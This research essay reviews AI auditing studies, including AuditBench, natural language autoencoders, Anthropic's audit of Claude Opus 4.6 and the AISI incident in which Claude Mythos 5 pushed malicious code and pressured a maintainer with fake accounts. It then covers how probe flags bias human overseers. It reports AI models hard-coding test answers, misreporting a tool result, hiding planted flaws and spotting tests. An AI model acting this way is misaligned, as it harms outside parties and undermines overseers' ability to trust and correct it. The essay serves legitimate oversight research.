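Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training data were crucial to success in earlier work on this task. Tools for reading internals could help auditors succeed, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that they did so by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour to the documents that caused it. The exercise is therefore better evidence for combining internals with training data than for using internals alone. Four teams are also too few to separate a tool's value from its users' skill.

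Outputs alone aren't always enough either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 exercise by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, in which auditors who could use only the models' inputs and outputs failed to identify which models were sandbagging.

### Fifty-six flawed models

AuditBench replaces human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the same audit with different tools. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on invented documents that describe it. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods, and the one that explicitly penalised confessions worked better. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2), all with the same invented name.

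The auditing agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most versions of the test it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for every combination of model and tool.

The best tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. One made the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, another made it write the user's next message, and a third supplied the first words of the model's answer. A helper model wrote many varied prompts for each tool.

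| What the agent had besides chat | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text to continue, with a helper | 58.0% |
| User messages to write, with a helper | 53.2% |
| First words of an answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changes to activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Without the helper, the first three tools did no better than chat alone. The agents often didn't use these tools. For instance, in two thirds of the audits where raw text completion was available, they never used it.

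Five tools read or changed the models' internals, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models trained on conversations and given the same weaker training. On models given the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. This is worrying because auditors most need to look inside models that hide their flaws well.

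The researchers had refined their tools on 12 of the models, all with the weaker training, so some of the benefit on similar models may come from that tuning. But tuning can't explain everything, because the raw text tool was also tuned this way, and on models trained on documents it still succeeded in 82.6% of audits after the stronger training, compared with 86.6% after the weaker.

On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. The scoring was also generous, since a company that received ten guesses about each of its models would have to investigate them all. Every model in the test had a flaw and the agent knew it, so the results don't show how often it would report a flaw in a model that had none.

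### Good evidence that auditors failed to use

An internals tool can find the right clue without helping the auditor. When one AuditBench model couldn't solve a programming problem, it cheated by writing code that returned the expected test answers. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that researchers can label, gave the auditing agents a strong hint by picking out features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

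Sheshadri and colleagues found the same difficulty with text. Summaries of conversations with one model described its growing enthusiasm directly, but the agents mistook it for flattery. With clues from either source, an auditor has to think of the right hypothesis before testing it. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even at the time, and they expect more capable agents to need less help.

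The summaries came from Petri, an automated auditor that puts models through long test conversations. They helped agents find some flaws but made others harder to find. Agents with the summaries found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for agents without them. But agents with the summaries found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 audits, compared with 60 for agents without them.

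Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as other agents. Half of them also used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself, a question other agents hardly ever raised. This is the best evidence here for hiding other teams' findings from auditors at first. However, the effect on people may differ. The summaries were also poor guides to most of the planted flaws because Petri's standard scenarios focus on opportunities for sabotage. A company could give earlier findings to some auditors and have others start without them.

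### Autoencoders in the 2025 exercise

Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, did better than other tools for reading internals in an audit of the model that Marks and colleagues made. Anthropic reports that an AI auditor with an autoencoder uncovered the model's hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, even without access to the training data. Without an autoencoder, auditors succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, even with the other tools.

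In the successful audits, auditors usually examined the model's behaviour first. An auditor would ask for a recipe, notice that the model had added chocolate, and then apply the autoencoder to the answer. From the autoencoder's descriptions, the auditor learned that the habit was a known bias of reward models, which explained why the model did it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that autoencoders didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits auditors discovered. The autoencoders mainly helped auditors connect a habit to its cause.

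This largely reconciles the result with AuditBench, where the auditor only had to identify what the model did. Sending a model many different prompts is a good way to find a strange habit, whereas a description of its activations may reveal a motive that it never states in its answers. The 2025 model had also learned from invented documents, and in AuditBench, reading internals helped most with models trained that way. AuditBench didn't test natural language autoencoders, so the two studies can't show which tool would work better in a direct comparison.

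Two details may have inflated the autoencoder's results. The researchers trained it on a layer where earlier work had already located the model's representation of reward-model bias, and the output of autoencoders trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models. An auditor who knew nothing about the flaw wouldn't have known which layer to choose. The researchers also modified the AI grader. They thought an earlier version gave too little credit for evidence from internals, so they added a rule to credit it. The change seems reasonable, and they settled the rules before grading all the audits, but it favours the kind of evidence that an autoencoder provides.

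Auditors sometimes did worse with more information. Those that could search only the model's first-stage training data, which contained the invented documents, did better than those that could search all the training data. Auditors with all the data assumed that the flaw came from later training and spent most of their time looking there. The autoencoder did not help auditors with only the first-stage data, because they found the documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model".

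### How Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the auditors didn't know what flaws it had, or whether it had any. The audit was blind in that sense, but nobody had a list of known flaws to check the results against. In the cases that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, the auditors usually saw strange behaviour first and then used the model's internals to explain it.

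Early versions of the model, for example, sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such conversation, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The user had mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

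In another case, automated tests of the model's behaviour showed that it sometimes ignored the results of its tools. The researchers asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict.

The model had misreported what the tool returned, which an overseer might call dishonest. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. They mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave that answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. A second method, which traces how parts of a model's computation contribute to its answer, also showed that the model had calculated 491 in advance. The auditors had already seen the misreporting, and the internals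 supported a milder interpretation of it.

The main exception was test awareness. The autoencoder detected signs of it in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, though the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. Anthropic reported a figure below 1% for real conversations on Claude's website, a difference that reading the outputs would not have revealed.

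Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed when it should. They rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more like real use, and signs of awareness became less common or stayed the same in all 11. Adjusting the model's activations towards or away from test awareness also moved the measure in the expected direction. These checks support comparisons between tests, but they don't show that the model recognised exactly 16% of the destructive coding tests.

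Even here, researchers had a reason to look for unwritten suspicions of a test because Claude models had sometimes written in their outputs that they suspected one.

### The UK cyber-testing incident

Investigators of a serious incident in July 2026 also started from behaviour. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access and ran without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code (AISI, 2026).

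Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines one main transcript in depth and then the other eight. The investigators therefore knew which runs had gone wrong before they tried to explain them.

AISI's investigators worked from the model's behaviour and written reasoning. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulations. The model often gave invalid arguments that its targets were simulated people. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, if they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

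An overseer who read only the chain of thought might have accepted the excuse. The researchers found the contradiction by asking the model the question separately and comparing its answer with its actions, which required no access to internals. Inspecting internals might show whether the model believed its own argument during the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such attacks as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

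Anthropic also used text to find earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an AI search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The search missed a fourth, which was in a set of transcripts from runs with internet access that the company discovered while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned a far larger collection of transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

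The cases Anthropic chose to describe may not be typical of its audits. But they are consistent with the successful autoencoder audits, in which auditors mostly used internals to explain behaviour someone had already noticed.

### Must the evidence end in behaviour?

Redwood Research's argument that evidence of misalignment has to be behavioural applies even to very good internals tools. Suppose a tool indicates that the coding agent's latest change will deliberately damage the industrial machine, but no engineer can see how, even after an explanation. Redwood Research wouldn't expect that warning to lead to a strong response.

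Under this argument, internals can still help auditors find an input that makes the model misbehave, or support one interpretation of misbehaviour over another, as they did with the arithmetic problem. A company's staff could take extra precautions because of a reading that wouldn't convince outsiders, and the company could commit in advance to act on certain readings. But Redwood Research warns against searching too hard for a damning input, because with enough effort an auditor might make any model look misaligned.

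The prediction about how people would respond rests mostly on intuition. In the online discussion of Redwood Research's essay, one reader suggested testing the prediction against past responses to dangers such as tobacco and ozone-depleting chemicals. Another pointed out that doctors sometimes treat patients who have no outward symptoms because of a recording of their brain activity, since similar recordings have predicted illness before. A probe with an equally good record might persuade people too. The essay's author doubted that such a record would add much unless it covered many cases of misalignment in models already in use.

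Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) that reading a model's internals has weaknesses as serious as those of reading its outputs. People who favor inspecting internals usually argue that a deceptive AI can easily write whatever its overseers want to read but would struggle to fake its own computation. Nanda replies that they hold the two methods to different standards, because they focus on the weaknesses of reading outputs and overlook those of reading internals. Models store many concepts in overlapping patterns, and the tools that try to separate them make errors. Auditors who find no sign of deception also can't easily tell whether it is absent or they missed it.

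Nanda uses "reliable" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, a much higher standard than most safeguards have to meet. He doubts that either approach can achieve this for an AI far more intelligent than people. He still favours inspecting internals, because its errors may differ from those of other checks, and he has since told 80,000 Hours that he has become "a big convert to probes". He doubts that inspecting internals is enough on its own, and the 12% to 15% success rate in the autoencoder audit gives no reason to think it is.

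Nanda thought reading the chain of thought was an easier way to improve safety. That view now looks less sound, because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their steps. Commenters on his essay had already warned that chain-of-thought monitoring might not work on the models that most need it.

The best reply to both arguments is that a reading of internals needn't be the final evidence. One reader argued in reply to Redwood Research that if a probe for deception works well enough, a flag can prompt further work that either produces evidence people can understand or reveals a false alarm. In AuditBench, a reading of internals led to such evidence about a model that was secretly biased against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in one of 16 audits with chat alone and in eight with sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders picked out features about regulation and criticism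 of government, which prompted the agent to ask the model about AI policy.

Readings can also lead auditors to look for faults that don't exist. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered activations to make models more honest, the models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have. Agents followed these false leads, which helps explain why this tool did worse than the others.

Inputs and outputs can also provide good leads. Two of the tools that used only these exposed the bias against regulation in 15 of 16 audits, nearly twice as many as sparse autoencoders did. To learn what a model does, an auditor should probably start by sending it many varied prompts, then inspect internals if its behaviour is hard to explain or if it may be behaving well only because it has recognised a test.

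## What a warning does to the person who reads it

An overseer who inspects internals first avoids being swayed by the agent's report, but a probe's result can sway them too. They know what to look for when the probe flags something, and have a reason to stop looking when it doesn't. Most of the evidence comes from radiology, where software has flagged suspicious scans for decades, so it applies to probes only by analogy.

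### Flags and silence

The coding agent that loosened a strict test called the change a simplification. An overseer who knows that a deception probe fired may read "simplification" as a cover story, while one who knows that the probe did not fire may read it as routine tidying and never compare the old test with the new one.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, found both effects in the same people. Five radiologists read 90 chest X-rays in each of four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They had no help in the first session. In the other three, they saw each X-ray labelled "Normal" or "Abnormal" and believed that an AI had chosen the label. The researchers had in fact chosen the labels and made 12 of them wrong.

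| Wrong label | Radiologists' error | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Normal" on an X-ray showing cancer | No follow-up | 2.7% | 21% to 33% |
| "Abnormal" on a healthy X-ray | Unnecessary follow-up | 51% | 81% to 86% |

The top row is based on only four X-rays, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a 2017 meta-analysis that found an effect in the same direction, with wrong computer advice making a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely.

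Radiology software often draws a box on the scan, but a probe's flag would more likely be a line of text beside the report. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested text messages shown beside mammograms and found that changing the message affected how well people detected cancer. A company should therefore test the wording of its flags on overseers before using them.

The absence of a flag may matter more than a flag, because most outputs get none. Bernstein and colleagues describe an earlier study by Alberdi and colleagues, in which the software had failed to mark some cancers. Only 21% of readers who used the software reported a cancer in these cases, compared with 46% of readers who worked without it.

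In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read 758 mammograms without AI and again at least six weeks later with it. When they could see the AI's result, those who read first withdrew 66 of their earlier suspicions and added 2. The radiologist who read second withdrew 102 and added 4. Most of the 168 withdrawals were correct, but 57 concerned women who had cancer. Some of these changes would probably have happened without the AI, as with the pathologists.

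A hint of this effect also appears in ordinary practice. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed more than 460,000 women in Germany. Two radiologists read each woman's scans, and software tagged 57% of the examinations as normal. Radiologists who used the AI viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those the software left unclassified. The two radiologists found 13 cancers per 100,000 tagged examinations when at least one of them used the AI viewer, and 23 when neither did. This gap is only slightly larger than chance would readily produce, and radiologists chose which viewer to use for each examination, so it is weak evidence that the tag made them miss cancers.

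### What the same verdict is worth

Suppose that one output in 100 is bad, and that a probe has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.02. Among 10,000 outputs, it flags 80 of the 100 bad ones and 198 of the 9,900 good ones. The chance that a flagged output is bad is

80/(80 + 198) = 0.29.

An overseer now reads the flagged outputs without knowing about the flags. Working unaided, they reject 70% of bad outputs and 10% of good ones, so they reject 56 of the 80 bad outputs and about 20 of the 198 good ones. If the probe and the overseer both judge an output to be bad, the chance that it is bad rises to

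56/(56 + 19.8) = 0.74.

Suppose instead that the overseer knows about the flag, and that suspicion leads them to reject 90% of bad outputs and 50% of good ones. They reject 72 bad outputs and 99 good ones, and the chance is only

72/(72 + 99) = 0.42.

An overseer's verdict of "bad" multiplies the odds that the output is bad by 0.7/0.1 = 7 if they don't know about the flag, but by only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 if they do. A manager who treats the informed overseer's verdict as independent confirmation of the flag will be far too confident that the output is bad.

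Some of the overseer's shift is reasonable, because someone who knows that the chance of a bad output is 29% instead of 1% should reject on weaker evidence. But under the standard statistical model of such judgements, an overseer who could still tell good outputs from bad as well as before could reach a 90% hit rate with a false alarm rate of about 30%. This overseer's false alarm rate was 50%, so they have also become worse at telling good outputs from bad.

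Overseers are also partly right to relax when the probe doesn't flag an output. In this example, only about one unflagged output in 490 is bad. But the company depends on the overseer to catch those 20 bad outputs, because the probe missed them.

### When people and machines make the same mistakes

The 74% figure depends on the assumption that the probe's and the overseer's errors are independent given the truth. Among good outputs, the overseer must be equally likely to reject those the probe flagged and those it didn't, and the same must hold among bad outputs. Hiding the flag from the overseer removes one source of correlation, but the same feature of an output can still mislead both the probe and the overseer.

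For example, an honest report might describe removing several outdated tests, which could both set off the probe and make the overseer suspicious. Suppose the overseer, without seeing any flags, rejects 40% of the good outputs that the probe flagged. The chance that an output is bad when both reject it is then

56/(56 + 79.2) = 0.41,

about as low as if the overseer had seen the flag.

Combining human and model judgements can add little when both make the same mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people recruited online, on tasks that included detecting deception. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items. When the researchers used confidence to choose between the model's answer and the human one, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.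 On the deception tasks, the model's confidence did not predict whether it was right.

People's mistakes and the model's overlapped less on a set of tests in which AI agents attempt sabotage. People noticed warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. A company could benefit from both skills if it knew which cases to send to people. Xu and colleagues suggest using probes to find cases where a model is confident but wrong. Their participants were laypeople and their model was small, so trained overseers working with a stronger model might do better or worse.

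A company can directly measure the mistakes that overseers share with the probe by having them review outputs it knows to be good, without showing them the probe's flags. If they reject flagged outputs more often than unflagged ones, something in the outputs is misleading both them and the probe. The company could then measure how much bias the flags add by showing them to a second group of overseers.

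### Separate judgements with a tiebreaker

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then makes the final decision, with a method in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. Under the second method, their verdict stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't.

The researchers tested the method on 10 existing datasets rather than running it live. The datasets contained 41,809 judgements in total, some made by people alone and some made with AI advice, on cases that included skin lesions, deepfake videos and fake hotel reviews. For each case, the researchers formed every possible pair of the judgements people had made alone and calculated how often the method would have given the right answer.

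Separate judgement was more accurate in all 10 sets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The researchers then compared separate judgement with advice that came with an explanation, using another 50,390 judgements by 1,423 people under 16 conditions. Separate judgement was more accurate in 11 of these conditions, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three.

All three losses came from the hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time. If each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, the method's accuracy is

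pa + p(1 − a)p + (1 − p)ap.

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right and the tiebreaker agrees with them, and where only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees with it. When p and a are both 0.8, accuracy is 90%. When p is 0.51 and a is 0.87, as for the hotel reviews, accuracy is about 69%, far below the AI's 87% alone. Overseers who can't read the code they are judging would be little use as tiebreakers.

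Separate judgement works mainly because people resist good advice. When the AI was right and contradicted a person's first judgement, the person switched to its answer only 34% of the time, whereas an independent tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. But when the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker rejected its answer in only 47% of disagreements, while advised people kept their own correct answer in 80%. Separate judgement was about 10 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 12 points less accurate when it was wrong, so it did better on average because the AI was right 77% of the time. A company worried mainly about its probe's misses should therefore not rely on the average gain.

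The worked example can show what a tiebreaker adds. Suppose an informed overseer relaxes when there is no warning, and so rejects only 40% of unflagged bad outputs and 2% of unflagged good ones. The last row assumes independent errors.

| Who decides | Bad outputs rejected, of 100 | Good outputs rejected, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| The probe alone | 80 | 198 |
| An overseer who never learns of the flags | 70 | 990 |
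| An overseer who first learns whether the probe fired | 80 | 293 |
| The probe and an overseer separately, with a tiebreaker | 83 | 135 |

Hiding the flag and then ignoring it is worse than showing it, because the company discards what the probe found. Separate judgement works best, but the tiebreaker has to read about 1,190 of the 10,000 outputs.

In the data that Berger and colleagues used, the tiebreakers didn't know that anyone had disagreed. In a real company, a person who saw only disputed cases would soon realize they were disputed, and might become more suspicious. Mixing in some undisputed cases would help prevent that.

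### Recording a judgement before seeing the flag

A company with too few people for a tiebreaker in every dispute could use a procedure built on the hidden screen:

1. Screens run first and block only outputs that are dangerous to open.
2. Software mixes flagged and unflagged outputs.
3. The overseer judges each output and records a verdict without seeing any flags.
4. Software reveals the flag, or its absence.
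5. A log keeps the original verdict, any change and the reason for it.

A company may need to block an output that is dangerous to open, such as one containing a file that runs harmful code on the overseer's computer. The reason is safety, regardless of how people judge. But blocking an output reveals that it was flagged, just as halting an agent does, so the company should block as little as possible and have a specialist open the rest on an isolated machine.

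In a cascade, every case that reaches a person has already raised suspicion. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues show how much this can change a reader's judgments. They gave radiologists a set of mammograms without telling them that half showed cancer. Reading without AI, the radiologists caught 81% of the cancers and cleared 67% of the healthy women. The radiologists who had originally read the same mammograms during ordinary screening caught 61% and cleared 98%. The two groups also differed in other ways; for instance, only the original radiologists knew the women's biopsy history.

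Mixing also has a drawback, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets that appeared half of the time, 16% of those that appeared 10% of the time and 30% of those that appeared 1% of the time. A company therefore shouldn't mix more unflagged outputs in with the flagged ones than it needs to. Planting bad reports could keep overseers alert.

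Kunar tested whether people miss fewer cancers in mammograms if they record an answer before seeing software's marks on the image. She trained 20 people, mostly students, for the task. One image in 10 contained a cancer, and some of the marks were wrong. Participants missed 29% of cancers when the marks came with the image and 21% when the marks came after they had recorded an answer, with no significant difference in false alarms. Recording an answer first helped most when the mark was in the wrong place. When the mark was correct, recording first raised the share of cancers missed from 6% to 11%.

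Eye-tracking research by Du-Crow and colleagues suggests that people search an image less thoroughly if they know the software will check it later. Kunar's overall result suggests that this needn't outweigh the software's benefit, but her participants typically spent only a second or two on each image. An overseer who expects a probe to catch what they miss might save much more effort by skimming a long log.

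The company should also give weight to the recorded verdict, for example by requiring a second person to agree before anyone overturns it. Delaying information did little to help participants in the reoffending experiment, who had not recorded their own overall verdict before they saw it.

The German screening programme already delays its warnings. When the software finds an examination highly suspicious, it shows an alert only after the radiologist has judged the examination normal, and asks them to reconsider. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Overall, the groups that used the AI viewer found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women. This difference can't all be attributed to the alerts, because the viewer also showed "normal" tags and examinations weren't assigned at random.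 The study also didn't establish how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

Overseers should be required to see flags at this stage. When Kunar let participants choose whether to see the marks, they looked at them on only 34% of trials and missed more cancers than when the marks appeared automatically.

A flag's effect also depends on what it contains. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini, with help from an AI fact-checker. On the sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, seeing its reasoning and verdict made people less accurate than they were unaided when it was wrong. Seeing only its search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71% to 79% when it was right and didn't lower it when it was wrong. After practice, the quotations no longer helped, and seeing the reasoning,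 verdict and confidence together made people less accurate overall.

Software can show the overseer where in the log a probe's score jumped, even though the probe can't quote evidence. Radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' study missed fewer cancers when the "Abnormal" labels came with a box around the suspicious area, although the session with boxes always came last. Telling overseers that the screen makes mistakes may also help, if the warning is forceful enough. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) found that a mild warning had no effect but a stronger one reduced over-reliance.

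If a company logs when overseers change their judgments after seeing a flag, it can calculate how often they give in to correct flags and how often to false ones. In Berger and colleagues' data, people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of disagreements where the AI was right and 20% where it was wrong, so they did only slightly better than if they had switched indiscriminately.

But keeping a record can add to the bias. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, radiologists wrongly ordered follow-up for 86% of the healthy patients labeled "Abnormal" when they believed the AI's result would stay on file, and for 80.5% when they believed it would be deleted. Agreeing with a machine may feel safer when others can later see that it raised an alarm. To counter this, a company should assess overseers by whether they were right, and count both mistaken rejections and mistaken acceptances as errors,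 even when the probe made the same mistake.

### What the procedure costs

Most of the cost is labour. In the worked example, overseers who read only flagged outputs would read 278. If the company mixed in four unflagged outputs for each flagged one, they would read 1,390, and about 6% of those would be bad instead of 29%. At twenty minutes each, the reading would take about 463 hours instead of 93. Tiebreakers add more labour, and between 22% and 49% of cases in Berger and colleagues' data needed one.

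The radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study took no extra time when they recorded a verdict first, so most of the delay would come from waiting for a second person. The agent's code can't be used during that wait, which is acceptable for a weekly update to an industrial machine but not for an urgent repair to one that has stopped.

The overseer can also miss context the flag would have given them. If a probe fires while the agent edits an obscure settings file, an overseer who doesn't know the probe fired may never open the file. They can go back once they see the flag, but reopening a finished case takes effort, and they now have a verdict to defend. The radiologists who saw the AI's assessment only after recording a diagnosis also found it less useful than those who saw it from the start.

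Some cases are too urgent for this procedure. Software should pause the agent if it can do so safely, to give the overseer time to judge. If someone has to decide within minutes, it makes sense to show them the flag at once, even though the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* relied more on the AI under a countdown. Whoever keeps the log should then note that the overseer knew about the flag, so that nobody later mistakes a 42% case for a 74% one.

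Other cases, such as METR's 1,300 transcripts, are too long for an overseer to read from start to finish without guidance. Software could instead show the overseer a mix of passages that a screen flagged and passages chosen at random, without labels. The overseer would judge each passage before seeing the flags, then read further wherever the flags and their judgement differed. This keeps the first judgement independent, but it would probably miss sabotage if an agent spread it over many steps that each look harmless alone.
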